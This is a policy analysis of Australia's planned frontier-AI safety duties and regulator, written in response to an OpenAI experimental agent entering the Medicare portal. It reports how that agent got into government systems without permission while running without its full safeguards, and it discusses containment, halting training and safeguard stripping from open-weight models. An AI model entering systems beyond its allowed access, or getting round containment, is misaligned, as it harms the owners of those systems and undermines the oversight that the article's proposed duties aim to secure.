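The recommendation on crisis plans is the easiest to check because it has a deadline. Agencies responsible for national crisis plans are to consider how AI could affect the hazards those plans cover. They are to report their findings and proposed changes by the end of 2026, which was less than four weeks away on 5 December.

The idea applies well beyond cyber security. An agency with a plan for a long power failure, for example, might have assumed that an attack on the grid would take a skilled team weeks to prepare and would hit one company at a time. If AI agents can prepare attacks on many companies at once in hours, the agency may have planned for too few people on call and too slow a way to reach them. Planners also have to consider what happens if their responders rely on AI tools that fail in the same emergency.

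Agencies have seven weeks between the announcement and the deadline, which is enough time to reread their plans and note the obvious problems, but not to rehearse the revised plans. People usually discover errors such as a wrong phone number during an exercise. The agencies could report on time and still leave most of the work for 2027.

The terms of reference specifically included escalation, meaning how news of an incident reaches people with authority. The government did worst here, taking nine days to pass news of the Medicare breach from a public inbox to the Prime Minister's office. Bot Mutiny's and EconoTimes's accounts of the recommendations concentrate on reporting by companies and on criminal law, and neither describes a remedy for the government's slow escalation.

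The remedy could be simple. Agencies could agree to pass any message from an AI developer about its own model to ASD and the National Cyber Security Coordinator within hours, even if nobody has confirmed it, and give developers one number to call. This would produce some false alarms and require someone to staff the phone at night. But a law that makes companies report within a day or two will achieve little if the report then waits in an inbox for a day and a half.

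### The 2024 audit

Ministers had reason to doubt Services Australia's readiness well before the breach. In 2024 the Australian National Audit Office (ANAO), the federal government's independent auditor, examined the management of cyber security incidents at Services Australia and at AUSTRAC, which tracks money laundering and other financial crime.

The auditors rated the arrangements at Services Australia and AUSTRAC "partly effective", according to Information Age's *govt agencies unprepared for significant cyber incident*. They also found that neither agency was well placed to keep its services running, or to recover, after a major breach. The ANAO recorded that Services Australia agreed to ten recommendations and AUSTRAC to nine.

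The audit examined how the agencies handled incidents, so it does not show that the Medicare portal was insecure. Handling an incident includes detecting it and reporting it quickly. Two years after the audit, Services Australia did not notice an intruder in June and took five days to tell ASD about it in September. The June break-in did not test the agency's ability to recover from a major breach, because the agent caused very little damage.

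Services Australia accepted its auditor's ten recommendations. Some may have helped, and the agency might have done even worse without them, but accepting them did not solve the problem. This is a reason not to read too much into the word "accepts" in November 2026.

The ANAO also reported that bodies across government made 31% of the cyber security incident reports that ASD received in 2022–23. Their share of actual incidents may be lower, since a department is probably much more likely than a small business to tell ASD. In a survey the ANAO cited, 82% of government bodies said they had a plan for responding to incidents, more than in 2022. They were assessing themselves, however, and those with a plan may not be able to carry it out at short notice.

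The audit also weakens the case for keeping all of the 2026 review secret. The ANAO published an unflattering assessment of the same agency's handling of cyber incidents without waiting for the agency to fix everything.

### Is the government blaming OpenAI for its own weak website?

The day after Albanese revealed the breach, Jha (2026), in *What does the OpenAI Medicare hack reveal about Australia's cyber security?*, asked how ready government systems were for capable AI agents and who was responsible for securing them. Kwon's advice to Australian organisations to protect their websites better also concerned this readiness. The advice was fair, but Kwon was not the best person to give it because Kwon's company had just broken into one of those websites.

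The suspicion that the November package shifts blame away from the government has some basis. In their release, ministers described "a rogue AI agent" that had "infiltrated" government websites, and called OpenAI's disclosure "inadequate". Bot Mutiny quotes no equally blunt judgement from them about Services Australia. The agent's failure at the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare also counts against the government, because it shows that one federal agency kept out the same model that morning, when it was apparently trying to answer the same question.

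The recommendations are more balanced than the release. At least four of the reported proposals concern the government's own staff, systems and plans, and the stocktake began six weeks before the review came out. The reviewers also had good reasons to ask more of companies, however weak the portal was. OpenAI ran an experimental agent on the live internet without its full safeguards, and only OpenAI had records of what the agent had done. If Services Australia had kept the agent out, OpenAI would still have had agents trying to get into other people's systems, and Australia would probably have heard even less about it.

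Marles gave most of the government's response to its critics. He said the report showed that Australia already had "really good cybersecurity protections", and that the agencies overseeing them were "among the best in the world". He added that Australians should have "an enormous sense of confidence".

His praise for the agencies may well be deserved. Nothing in the public record suggests that ASD, one of those agencies, was slow once it heard about the breach. But excellent specialists at ASD do not make every other agency's websites secure, and ASD could not act on an email it had not seen. The claim about protections is harder to accept, because the agent got past the ones at Services Australia and nobody there noticed. Marles was also relying on a report that the public cannot read and that praises agencies including ASD, which helped to produce it and is part of his own Defence portfolio.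 Burke was more convincing when he said that both "our laws and our systems" had to keep up with the technology.

The critics are most clearly right about consequences. Under the plan, a frontier AI company that neglects its security controls will face a regulator and significant penalties, while an agency that leaves an old server online will face questions from its minister and perhaps, a year or two later, from the auditor. Giving a regulator the same powers over agencies would not help much, because fining a government department would mostly move public money around. Publishing the stocktake results, at least as totals for each department, would put more pressure on agencies. So would another ANAO audit of Services Australia, which could check what happened to the ten recommendations from 2024 without relying on assurances from Marles or the agency.

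## Why did Australia move from voluntary guardrails to mandatory rules?

The Labor government first proposed mandatory AI rules in September 2024, 21 months before OpenAI's agent got into the Medicare portal. It dropped that proposal in 2025 and returned to binding rules in July 2026, before anyone in Canberra knew about the breach. The breach therefore cannot explain why Australia wanted mandatory rules, but it helps explain why the November duties apply to frontier AI companies, since the July plan was mostly about data centres.

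### The 2024 guardrails

By early 2024 the government had accepted that voluntary promises were not enough. It reported broad agreement in a 2023 public consultation that they would not prevent harm, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Proposals Paper for Introducing Mandatory Guardrails for AI in High-Risk Settings* (2024). Ed Husic, then Minister for Industry and Science, released that paper in September 2024 with a voluntary standard. Businesses could use the standard immediately, while the department consulted for four weeks on making nearly the same practices compulsory for high-risk AI. In *The Albanese Government acts to make AI safer*, Husic (2024) said the standard would give businesses certainty "ahead of implementing mandatory guardrails", so they had good reason to treat it as preparation for a law.

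The National Artificial Intelligence Centre's *Voluntary AI Safety Standard* (2024) contains ten guardrails. In outline, an organisation should:

1. Decide who is accountable for its AI, and publish how it governs it.
2. Identify risks, reduce them and keep looking for new ones.
3. Protect its AI systems, and check the quality and origin of its data.
4. Test AI before using it and monitor it afterwards.
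5. Make sure that a person can oversee the system and step in.
6. Tell people when AI is making decisions about them, talking to them or producing what they see.
7. Give people a way to challenge what the AI did.
8. Share information about data, models and systems with the other organisations in the supply chain.
9. Keep records that let outsiders check all this.
10. Keep talking to the people its AI affects about their needs.

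The first nine voluntary guardrails closely match those the department proposed to make compulsory. The tenth differs, as the mandatory version would instead have required organisations to carry out a conformity assessment, a formal check to certify that they complied with the other guardrails.

The Department of Industry, Science and Resources wrote the standard mainly for "deployers", organisations that use AI in their products or their work. Its *Introduction to the standard* explains that most Australian businesses using AI are deployers and that they had the greatest need for help. The department left more complex guidance for developers to a later version. The standard therefore gave a company like OpenAI little guidance on how to train a model safely, and following it was voluntary.

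For the mandatory rules, the department proposed that organisations judge each use of AI by the harm it could do. They would consider how severe and widespread the harm might be to people's rights, health, safety and legal position, to particular groups, and to society. Software that decides whether a job applicant is suitable would count as high-risk because it can discriminate against people and shut them out of work. Software that fills in payroll forms from timesheets probably would not. Facial recognition is not necessarily high-risk when it unlocks a phone, but a shop that uses it to identify customers might have to comply with the rules.

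This method does not work well for general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT, because nobody can list everything people will do with them. The department proposed applying the guardrails to all such models, but also asked whether there was a better way to identify the risky ones, such as by the amount of computation used to train them. It thought AI agents were still "limited or in the early stages", but warned that they could cause more accidents as people used them more widely.

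The government could have put the guardrails into law by amending existing laws field by field, passing a framework law that changed several of them together, or passing a single AI Act for the whole economy. In November 2024 a Senate committee backed dedicated, economy-wide legislation for high-risk uses and wanted general-purpose models included, according to iTnews' *Gov should regulate 'high-risk' uses of AI, inquiry finds*. By then the government also had draft rules and a minister who wanted to go ahead.

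### Why the government changed its mind

Husic lost the industry portfolio to Tim Ayres in a cabinet reshuffle in May 2025, and the proposal went no further. Fraser (2026), a law researcher at Queensland University of Technology, writes in *Australia just outlined more ‘AI safety’ priorities* that the government abandoned two and a half years of consultation and expert advice "with almost no explanation". Fraser adds that the government spent 15 months and $200,000 convening an expert body to advise it on AI, then scrapped the body in February 2026.

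The government had also begun telling its own staff to use more AI, which made it less likely to start with a law about the technology's dangers. In August 2025 Steven Kennedy, the head of the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, told a productivity meeting that officials had tried to ban public servants from using their own AI accounts for work. "And we can't," he said. *We are walking and chewing gum at the same time* (Middleton, 2026) reports that a year later every department had a chief AI officer and "AI champions" to promote the technology.

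The National AI Plan, released on 2 December 2025, made the new position official. Existing laws would remain the foundation, with support from the new Australian AI Safety Institute. The government's reasons were mostly economic:

- Investment. The first of the plan's three goals was to capture the opportunity of AI, partly by attracting money from overseas. The government wanted to give businesses certainty and to reduce "regulatory friction" with other countries.
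- Productivity. It wanted more businesses to adopt AI, especially small ones. Many were unsure whether they would be liable if something went wrong, and the government preferred to explain how current law applied to them.
- Duplication. Privacy, consumer, discrimination and medical device laws already apply to AI, and the regulators who enforce them know their fields. Under a separate AI law, a hospital might have had to answer to two regulators for the same piece of software.

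The Department of Industry, Science and Resources cited some evidence for this in the plan. A Treasury review had found that Australians have the same strong consumer protections for AI products as for anything else they buy. The department also promised that the government would "not hesitate to intervene" if more regulation proved necessary.

The case for relying on existing law is reasonable for many uses of AI. Discrimination law still applies when an employer discriminates using software, and a regulator who has handled such complaints for decades may do better than a new AI office. But the same department had written in September 2024 that "our current regulatory system is not fit for purpose" for the risks of AI. Fraser objects that the government never acknowledged the contradiction. It could have argued that the 2024 assessment was wrong, or that the economic cost of the guardrails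 was too high, which people could then have judged.

The case is much weaker for the training of models. In 2024 the department had identified gaps in the law at this stage, when a developer is still building a model and outsiders may not know how. A privacy regulator can act when a company mishandles personal information, but no Australian regulator was responsible for checking whether an AI developer could control its experimental agents. The Safety Institute was to study such "upstream" risks but could only advise.

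Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at UNSW Sydney, made a broader objection in a National Press Club address on 25 February 2026, less than three months after the plan came out. He called the government "dangerously unprepared" for both the opportunities and the threats of AI. He also called for urgent regulation and for the resolve Australia had shown towards social media companies, according to UNSW Sydney's *‘Dangerously unprepared’* (2026).

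The government was not yet persuaded. On 1 April 2026, some 16 months after the Senate committee's final report, it tabled a reply that repeated the position of the National AI Plan. The Australian Government (2026) wrote that the Safety Institute "will not be a regulator" and that the government was working with the states on voluntary principles for data centres. But it also said it was considering where it might have to do more as new frontier capabilities emerged.

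### The July speech

In a speech at the University of Sydney on 15 July, Albanese promised rules that would be "clear, consistent and mandatory". He said the AI Standards would turn the government's expectations of large data centres, announced in March, into law. Operators would have to underwrite new power supply, pay the full cost of connecting to the grid, and put at least as much energy into the grid as they took out. They would also have to use as little water as possible and pay for any extra water infrastructure they needed.

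Albanese thought Australia could insist on this because AI needs land, energy and computing power, and Australia has plenty of land and sun. "We can set the terms," he said, but only before companies had built "whatever they want, wherever they want". He compared the situation to the early years of social media, when governments waited too long. This is a good argument about data centres, but Australia has much less leverage over a company that trains its models in another country and sells access over the internet.

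Albanese's other large promise was on copyright. He said no company should use Australian books, music, art or news to train AI unless the artist has control, including over the price, and called anything less "theft". SBS News' *Albanese reveals 'world-first' AI plan* (2026) reported that Anthropic had linked its investment in Australia to certainty about copyright policy. Albanese answered that good rules would attract business.

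By November that promise was in dispute. The Digital Creators Coalition (2026), which represents creative industries including film, music and publishing, wrote to Albanese on 2 November with "grave concerns" about options it understood the government to be considering. One was a statutory licence, which generally lets a company use a work for a fee without asking its owner. The coalition has an obvious interest in a high price for its members' work, but an artist who cannot refuse permission does not have the control that Albanese promised in July. The government had not released draft legislation on this either.

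In his speech, 26 days after OpenAI's agent entered the Medicare portal, Albanese offered little on the safety of the models themselves. He said the government did not aim to "legislate for every possible eventuality or risk", because Australia might then miss out on investment altogether. He did not propose requiring developers to test their models, secure them or report accidents. A commentary in Inside Story noted that he did not describe what the standards might entail. Strategic Analysis Australia's *Australia's AI complacency* was harsher, arguing that recent AI developments had exposed a "chest wound" in cyber security that the Prime Minister appeared not to have noticed.

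Politics in July explains much of the shift. Middleton describes state governments competing for investment, technology companies complaining that policy was incoherent, and a Labor Party split between those who wanted to offer frontier AI companies exemptions from the law and those who wanted to restrict the whole industry. Shortly before Labor's national conference, Albanese stepped in with a policy that gave something to each side. The new Office's instructions reflect the same compromise. According to the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Office of AI*, it is to design and legislate the standards and also to "unlock AI training in Australia". These two tasks may conflict if a safety rule makes Australia a less attractive place to train a model.

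### Five safety priorities, mostly old ones

On 20 July, five days after the speech, six ministers published a list of priorities for AI safety. Wells, Rishworth and colleagues, in *AI Consumer safety priorities*, promised work on five subjects, most of which had a history:

- A digital duty of care, led by Communications Minister Anika Wells. This law would make AI companies design their products to be safe and deal with potential harm before it happens. The government had first committed to such a duty in late 2024.
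- Privacy. Attorney-General Michelle Rowland would consult on a second round of reform, which the government had promised in 2024.
- Safety at work, as one subject for a forum of government, employers and unions on AI and employment.
- Consumer protection, including "surveillance pricing", where a shop uses what it knows about customers to set prices, and AI agents that buy things on people's behalf. Nine months earlier, Treasury had found consumer law basically adequate for AI.
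- Automated decisions by federal agencies. A royal commission had recommended reform in July 2023, after the Robodebt scheme used automated calculations to raise unlawful debts against people on welfare.

Fraser took the dates as evidence that the government had neglected these old initiatives for months or years, and doubted that anyone was responsible for making them fit together. That description is fair, but old promises can still be good ones. Fraser thought the duty of care might be a "bright spot" because it could apply to many services and harms.

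None of the five would clearly have dealt with the Medicare breach. They are meant to protect people as customers, workers or recipients of government decisions. OpenAI's agent was not serving an Australian customer when it got into the portal, and the damage was to a government agency's server.

### How much did the breach change?

Much of the November plan was in place before Albanese told the public about the breach on 24 September. He had already promised binding legislation, given early 2027 as the date for a bill and set up an office to write it. The law firm Baker McKenzie had called the July speech a significant shift in AI policy and wrote that "purpose-built AI regulation in Australia is back on the horizon". None of this can have been a response to the breach, because Services Australia first read OpenAI's email on 11 September.

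The government also appeared to be moving towards safety rules for frontier models. In the media release for the July speech, Albanese and colleagues listed safety, alongside energy and water, among the requirements for data centre and AI companies. By 20 July the Safety Institute had started testing frontier systems. PM&C's September consultation paper then raised safety conditions, including incident reporting, for companies that train frontier models in Australia. The Prime Minister's office heard of the breach only on 19 September, so officials had probably drafted most of that paper without knowing about it.

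The November plan included two measures that the government had not promised before 24 September: safety duties for every frontier AI company operating in Australia, wherever it trains its models, and a new regulator with power to impose penalties. In April, the government had explicitly said that the Safety Institute would not be a regulator. These two measures are the parts of the plan that could apply to a company like OpenAI, and they appeared within seven weeks of the disclosure.

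The content of the six duties supports the same conclusion. The 2024 guardrails already covered security, risk management, testing and published governance, so officials could adapt much of their earlier work. None of the ten guardrails covered telling the government quickly when something goes wrong, so that duty is new, and it addresses the most embarrassing part of the Medicare story.

Other events, such as the Hugging Face intrusion and Anthropic's disclosures in July, might have led to similar rules anyway. But the government did not announce a regulator after either one. Without the Medicare breach, the 2027 bill would probably still have had a chapter on safety, but a thinner one that dealt mainly with training inside Australia.

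Husic's guardrails might not have prevented the breach. The department wrote them for organisations that develop or deploy AI in Australia, and OpenAI's agent ran on an unreleased model. If the guardrails had become law in 2025, lawyers could have argued for months about whether they applied to the agent. But Australia would have had a regulatory scheme to amend in September 2026, which is quicker than writing a new one.

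### The inquiry's letter

Parliament's inquiry into AI also predates the disclosure. Both houses appointed the Joint Select Committee on 20 August with a wide remit, including copyright, national security and whether existing laws were adequate. The committee had questioned OpenAI's Jason Kwon about the breach by the time it sent early advice to Albanese on 13 October.

The committee gave its advice in an open letter with more than six pages of suggestions. *WTF now?! #56* (Bledsoe, 2026) lists copyright, data centres, standards, safety and AI literacy among the letter's subjects. The committee asked for independent experts inside AI companies, and wanted creators to be paid for their work and to keep control of it. It also recommended more investment in Australian AI infrastructure and, in response to concern about data breaches, closer oversight of the government's own systems. Its chair,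 Labor's Jo Briskey, said that not every member agreed with the overall approach but that they had reached consensus on the letter.

The independent senator David Pocock then complained that the Prime Minister's office had "pre-vetted" the letter's recommendations before the committee sent it, and worried that the government was using the committee for "a political purpose". *'Political' concerns after AI inquiry's letter vetted* (2026), a report by the news agency AAP in The Queenslander, confirms part of the vetting claim. AAP saw a marked-up copy on which a senior adviser had made several suggestions and written "fine" beside some of the content. Briskey and her co-chair, the Liberal senator Jonno Duniam, said the committee was working independently.

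The markings do not prove that the adviser changed anything. AAP did not report that the committee had adopted any of the suggestions, and Duniam, an opposition senator with little reason to protect Albanese, defended the process. Even so, this was a poor way to handle advice from an inquiry that is supposed to scrutinise the government. If the Prime Minister's office comments on recommendations before the inquiry delivers them, Albanese cannot easily present them later as independent support for his plan.

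Four weeks after the letter, Albanese announced the regulator without waiting for the committee's final report, which was due on 30 November. Dynamic Business reported that the committee then recommended a permanent parliamentary committee to monitor AI alongside the regulator. Pocock's complaint is a reason to take that recommendation seriously and to make sure the permanent committee does not send its drafts to the Prime Minister's office.

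### From risky uses to powerful models

In 2024 the government wanted to regulate any organisation that used AI in a risky way, such as a bank or a recruitment agency, along with the developers of general-purpose models. In November 2026 it proposed to regulate only the developers of the most capable models.

| | 2024 proposal | November 2026 plan |
|---|---|---|
| Who would have duties | Organisations that develop or use high-risk AI, and those behind any general-purpose model | Frontier AI companies |
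| What brings them under the rules | The harm a use could do, or a model's wide range of uses | How capable the company's models are |
| Telling people that AI made a decision | Yes | No such duty |
| Letting people challenge a decision | Yes | No such duty |
| Checks | Certification against the guardrails | Independent evaluation |
| Telling the government about incidents | No separate guardrail | Rapid notification |

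There are good reasons for the narrower aim. Only a handful of companies build frontier models, so a small regulator could get to know all of them. A business that uses such a model usually cannot inspect how the developer trained it, and could not have stopped the June breach. The narrower plan also spares thousands of small businesses from having to assess every piece of software they use, which was a drawback of the 2024 proposal.

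But the harms the department described in 2024 have not gone away. It cited résumé-screening software that discriminated against women applying for engineering jobs, and an AI-driven device that overestimated blood oxygen in patients with darker skin, so they received too little treatment. Neither harm requires a frontier model. A company could build a discriminatory hiring tool from an old, cheap model, and none of the six duties would apply to it.

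The plan may also miss general-purpose models that are capable but not among the most advanced. The 2024 proposal would have covered developers one or two generations behind the leaders, and organisations that adapted someone else's model for a risky purpose. The 2026 plan would cover these developers only if the bill defines "frontier" broadly, and organisations that adapt models may have no new duties.

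The July priorities would fill some of these gaps if the government delivers them. The digital duty of care could apply to a chatbot that harms its users. It fits less well where AI affects someone who never used it, such as a job applicant rejected by a program. The planned rules on automated decisions are for federal agencies, so they would not apply to a private employer. The privacy-policy disclosures due from 10 December will help little, since few applicants read such policies.

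A rejected applicant can still complain under discrimination law, but must first find out that a program made the decision and then show that it was unfair. The department noted in 2024 that proving a case under existing law was difficult in practice. The sixth and seventh guardrails would have required the employer to tell applicants about the program and give them a way to challenge the result.

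## Which companies would be covered, and what could the regulator do?

The November plan applies only to frontier AI companies. Xinhua reported that the standards would cover "all frontier AI companies operating in Australia", so the bill will have to define both "frontier" and "operating in Australia". Existing law offers little guidance. According to Legal 500, a legal directory, Australia has no single definition of AI in statute or case law. Regulators and courts often use the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development's definition, which covers any machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce predictions, content or decisions, including both spam filters and ChatGPT.

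### What makes a model "frontier"?

The government's working description of frontier AI, as the most advanced models of the day, depends on how a model compares with others. A model that leads in March could be well behind by December but still just as good at breaking into websites. If the bill kept this test, a company could escape its duties by waiting for a competitor to release a better model.

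The bill could use a fixed measure instead. The computation used to train a model is the easiest to count, and the European Union and California both use it. A company can estimate it before training starts. But engineers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation, so the threshold would need regular revision. Scores on tests of dangerous abilities, such as hacking, are closer to what the government worries about. But they aren't available until the model exists, and OpenAI's agent got into the Medicare portal while its model was still in training.

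Parliament could also let the regulator name the companies covered, with a right of appeal. Because there are so few leading developers, this might work best, perhaps combined with a computation threshold above which newcomers must notify the regulator.

### Open weights and adapted models

Some developers publish their models' weights, the billions of numbers a model learns in training, so that anyone can download and run the models. It is unclear whether the duties would apply to these developers. Telecompaper's *Australia plans AI safety regulator and mandatory incident reporting* describes the plan as covering companies "developing and operating" frontier models. Read strictly, that wording would exclude a developer that publishes its model's weights and leaves others to operate the model.

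Open-weight models are also hard to fit into the six duties. A company that runs a model on its own servers can monitor customers, fix flaws quickly or switch the model off. Once it has published the weights, it cannot do any of this to other people's copies, and users can strip out the safeguards, so the useful checks have to come before release. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published in London eight days after Albanese's announcement, lists "stronger safeguards for irreversible release" among ten gaps in British AI regulation. Australia's six duties, as announced, do not mention the problem.

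Mills writes that companies which only deploy or consume AI are not the main target, and remain under consumer, privacy and work safety law. A bank that uses ChatGPT to answer customers clearly belongs in this group. It is less clear whether a company that adapts someone else's model does, for example by downloading published weights and training them further on hacking exercises. The bill could treat such a company as a developer if its changes add dangerous abilities or remove safeguards.

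### Three companies and one website

Suppose three invented companies each build a frontier model. Banksia has its headquarters in San Francisco and an office in Sydney. Larch has nobody in Australia but sells online access to its model, including to Australians. Quill, also based abroad, publishes its model's weights for free and sells nothing.

"Operating in Australia" could mean having staff or property there, supplying a model to people there, or merely running an agent that reaches a computer there.

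| Company | Test 1: staff or property | Test 2: supply | Test 3: an agent reaches an Australian website |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banksia | Yes | Yes, if Australians use its model | Yes, if Banksia's own agent does so |
| Larch | No | Yes | Yes, if Larch's own agent does so |
| Quill | No | Arguable, since Australians download the model but buy nothing | Yes, if Quill's own agent does so; probably not if a stranger's copy does |

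Banksia is an easy case except for its corporate structure. Its Sydney office may well be a separate subsidiary that sells subscriptions, while the parent company trains the models. The bill has to bind the parent, because if the duties fell only on the subsidiary, sales staff in Sydney would be responsible for experiments they knew nothing about.

A test of staff or property is too narrow. The regulator could do nothing about Larch, which has many Australian customers, and Banksia could escape its duties by closing its Sydney office, which is the opposite of what the government wants. A supply test avoids both problems. It also fits Albanese's July speech, which Mansour, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in the law firm analysis *From Principles to Power Points*, read as a signal that access to the Australian market would come with conditions.

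A supply test would have covered OpenAI in June because the company was selling models to Australians, although the model that entered the Medicare portal was not for sale. The duties would have covered that model only if they applied to everything a covered company develops, including experimental models it never intends to release.

Quill is a much harder case. If publishing a model for free counts as supplying it, Quill operates in every country with internet access. It has no Australian customers to lose and no Australian income from which to pay a penalty. If someone in Perth runs Quill's model as an agent and it breaks into a hospital's records, Quill will probably have no log of the break-in and no way to stop it.

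The third test matters most if Larch stops selling to Australians. Its agents could still get into Australian websites, but under a supply test it would have no obligations to the regulator. Privacy law offers some precedent for a wider reach. In 2023 the Administrative Appeals Tribunal held that Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company, was carrying on business in Australia because its software collected images from Australian servers. The ruling had little practical effect, and in 2024 the Privacy Commissioner decided not to pursue Clearview further, with no public sign that the company had deleted Australians' images.

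Applied to AI, a test that broad could cover every frontier developer whose agents browse the web. Six continuing duties would be a heavy burden for a company whose only link to Australia is that its agent once loaded an Australian page. The bill could instead apply all six duties only to developers that supply AI in Australia, and require other developers only to give notice if their agents enter an Australian system without permission.

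### The regulator so far

Business Standard's *Australia to set up AI safety regulator with powers to penalise companies* (2026) reports that the government will write the regulator into its AI bills. That would make the regulator harder to abolish than the Office of AI. The government calls the regulator "targeted" and Mills calls it "dedicated". Both words suggest a body that deals only with AI, although it could still sit inside an existing agency.

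Six things are missing from the plan so far:

- The size of the penalties, and whether they would grow with a company's revenue.
- Powers of investigation. After the Medicare breach only OpenAI had records of what its agent had done, so a regulator that could not demand such records would depend on the company it was investigating.
- Power to stop a release or a training run. Penalties come after the event. The British committee treats "power to stop" as a gap of its own, separate from incident reporting and liability. An Australian order could keep a new model from Australian customers, but it could hardly halt training in California.
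- Funding. The regulator will need people who understand how developers train frontier models, and the developers can pay such people far more.
- Independence from ministers. The bill should say who appoints the head of the regulator, and whether a minister can direct it to drop a case. This matters more than usual because the same ministers are courting the same companies for investment.
- A start date, including how long companies will have to prepare.

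The government says the regulator can impose penalties, but it is also unclear what "impose" means. According to So, the regulator would have authority to set them. But the Australian Constitution reserves judicial power for the courts, so a federal regulator that wants a large civil penalty (a fine without a criminal conviction) normally has to sue for it. The regulator can issue an infringement notice for a smaller sum itself. The company can then pay to end the matter, or refuse and wait for the regulator to go to court.

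### What happened when eSafety fined X

Julie Inman Grant, the eSafety Commissioner and Australia's online safety regulator, has used this system with overseas technology companies. In February 2023 she issued a legal notice requiring Twitter to explain what it was doing about child sexual abuse material. Twitter merged into X Corp the next month, and the company left some of the questions unanswered. In October she issued an infringement notice for A$610,500.

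X did not pay and argued in the Federal Court that the original notice had gone to Twitter, which no longer existed as a company. The court rejected this in October 2024, and the Full Federal Court dismissed X's appeal in July 2025, 21 months after the infringement notice. Those rulings established that X had been obliged to answer, but not how much it owed, which the commissioner had asked the court to decide in a separate case begun in December 2023.

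The commissioner took a long time to win a case on a fairly simple question, whether a company had to answer a questionnaire. A frontier AI company could raise harder questions, such as whether its security controls were reasonable given what engineers knew at the time. The new regulator should expect its first contested penalty to take years. The case also suggests drafting the duties so that they follow a business through mergers and changes of name.

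Inman Grant had less success with an order that reached beyond Australia. In April 2024 she told X to remove videos of a stabbing in a Sydney church. X blocked them for users in Australia but left them up elsewhere. In May the Federal Court declined to extend a temporary order requiring X to hide them worldwide, and Inman Grant dropped the case in June.

The AI duties raise a similar difficulty because they concern how companies train and test models, and the leading companies do most of that work abroad. The regulator could reply that it is only setting terms for selling in Australia. That argument works for Larch, which has Australian sales to protect, but not for Quill. Even if the regulator won a penalty against Quill in an Australian court, it would struggle to collect it. American courts, for example, generally do not enforce another country's fines.

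### How large would a penalty have to be?

A fine of A$610,500 would be small for a company that spends more than US$500,000 a day searching its own records, as OpenAI was doing in October. A better guide to penalties is probably the planned digital duty of care, under which social media companies could face fines of up to A$109.2 million. Olivia Shen, a national security and AI expert, suggested that comparison in The Queenslander's *Good cop, bad cop* (2026). Shen thought a lower figure would seem too lenient, while a much higher one might put off investors.

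The Queenslander noted that even A$109.2 million might mean little to Google or OpenAI, and that Labor had baulked at fining social media companies a share of global revenue, as European data protection law allows. But Australian law already links some penalties to turnover. Mills gives the maximum for serious privacy breaches as A$50 million, but that is only part of the formula. Since December 2022, the maximum for a company has been the greatest of A$50 million, three times the benefit it gained, and 30% of its adjusted turnover over the period of the breach. Adjusted turnover excludes sales with no connection to Australia, so this formula is much gentler than a share of global revenue, but it would still let a penalty grow with a company's Australian business.

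Shen also warned that AI companies could more easily leave a small market like Australia than a large one. That is a real risk, although X kept serving Australians throughout its dispute with eSafety. A company that left would lose its Australian customers, but the government would lose its leverage over it, even though its agents could still cause trouble on Australian websites.

Hosting the training of frontier models would give Australia more leverage. In October, Parliament's AI committee proposed making early access for security agencies a condition of training new models in Australia, Xinhua reported. Anna-Maria Arabia, chief executive of the new Australian Council on AI Strategy, told the Australian Financial Review that the regulator would be effective only if Australia joined the frontier AI supply chain, according to So. Her claim seems too strong, since the regulator can also act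 on sales.

### Security controls at every stage

"Security" covers both keeping outsiders away from the model and keeping the model out of systems it has no permission to enter. The first especially means protecting the model's weights, because a thief who copies them can run the model without its safeguards. White describes the duty as "additional cybersecurity safeguards", which suggests the first, but OpenAI failed at the second in June.

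A company would comply in different ways as a model moved from training to release. During training, it might have agents read stored copies of web pages, limit any agent that needs the live internet to a short list of permitted sites, and set an alarm to go off if an agent starts probing a blocked page. Employees often use a model before the public does, sometimes giving it access to the company's own code, so the company would restrict what the model can change and record what it does. After release, the company would also have to watch for customers misusing the model.

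The government's phrase "all stages of development and deployment" seems broad enough to cover internal use, but the bill should include it explicitly. Otherwise, a company could argue that a model its staff use every day is neither in development nor deployed. The British committee lists a gap in the United Kingdom's controls on "internal deployment, training, and enforceable containment".

OpenAI has since added some controls of this kind, and Kwon told the parliamentary inquiry that staff can now stop training if a model misuses the internet. The regulator would need evidence that this works. It could ask for a drill in which a test agent tries to open a forbidden website and the company records how long staff take to notice and stop it. Logs alone would be weak evidence if nobody reads them, as in the Medicare breach.

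Companies will probably ask for exceptions. An agent that has only used stored web pages may work poorly on live ones, so its developer has a commercial reason to give it live access. The regulator could allow this if the agent's restrictions have been tested and a person on duty can stop it.

### Serious risks

To manage risks, a company would list what could go wrong with a model, test for those problems, reduce the risks, and name someone with authority to accept or refuse any risk that remains. It would have to repeat these steps whenever the model gained new tools. For example, a model that can only write text cannot enter a Medicare portal by itself, but it might if given a web browser.

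How much this duty adds will depend on how the bill defines "serious". The April 2025 version of OpenAI's own rulebook, the Preparedness Framework, dealt with "severe harm", which it defined as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The Medicare breach did far less harm than that. If the bill sets a similar threshold, OpenAI could comply without treating the breach as a serious risk. If the threshold is very low, companies will fill long registers with trivial risks that the regulator will have to read. One way to avoid both problems is to name certain events that always count as serious, such as an agent entering someone else's computer system without permission.

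The government has also not said who decides how much risk is acceptable. The British committee puts this first among the ten gaps it lists. If the company decides, the regulator can check only whether the company followed a procedure, and a company can follow a careful procedure and still make a reckless decision.

### Published frameworks

This is the duty the largest developers could meet soonest. OpenAI has its Preparedness Framework, Anthropic its Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework. In these documents, all three have named dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and described the extra protections they would apply as a model came close to having those abilities.

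These frameworks touch on every subject the Australian duty covers, but each company chose its own thresholds and largely judges for itself whether a model has reached them. In the April 2025 version of its framework, OpenAI wrote that it might adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. That version required safeguards before deployment for models with "High" capability, but required them during development only for models at the top level, "Critical". An experimental model below "Critical" that OpenAI never meant to deploy could therefore fall outside both requirements.

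The bill has to specify whether a company breaks the law by failing to follow its own framework. If a company only has to publish its framework and keep it current, it could ignore its commitments and still comply. But lawyers will advise companies to commit to less if the regulator can penalise them for breaking those commitments.

Parliament could limit that by setting out what every framework must include. For example, it could require each company to state how it contains agents during training, what would make it halt a model, and who can order the halt. After an incident like the one in June, the regulator could check whether the company had broken a written rule or had never had one.

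## How would mandatory incident reporting work?

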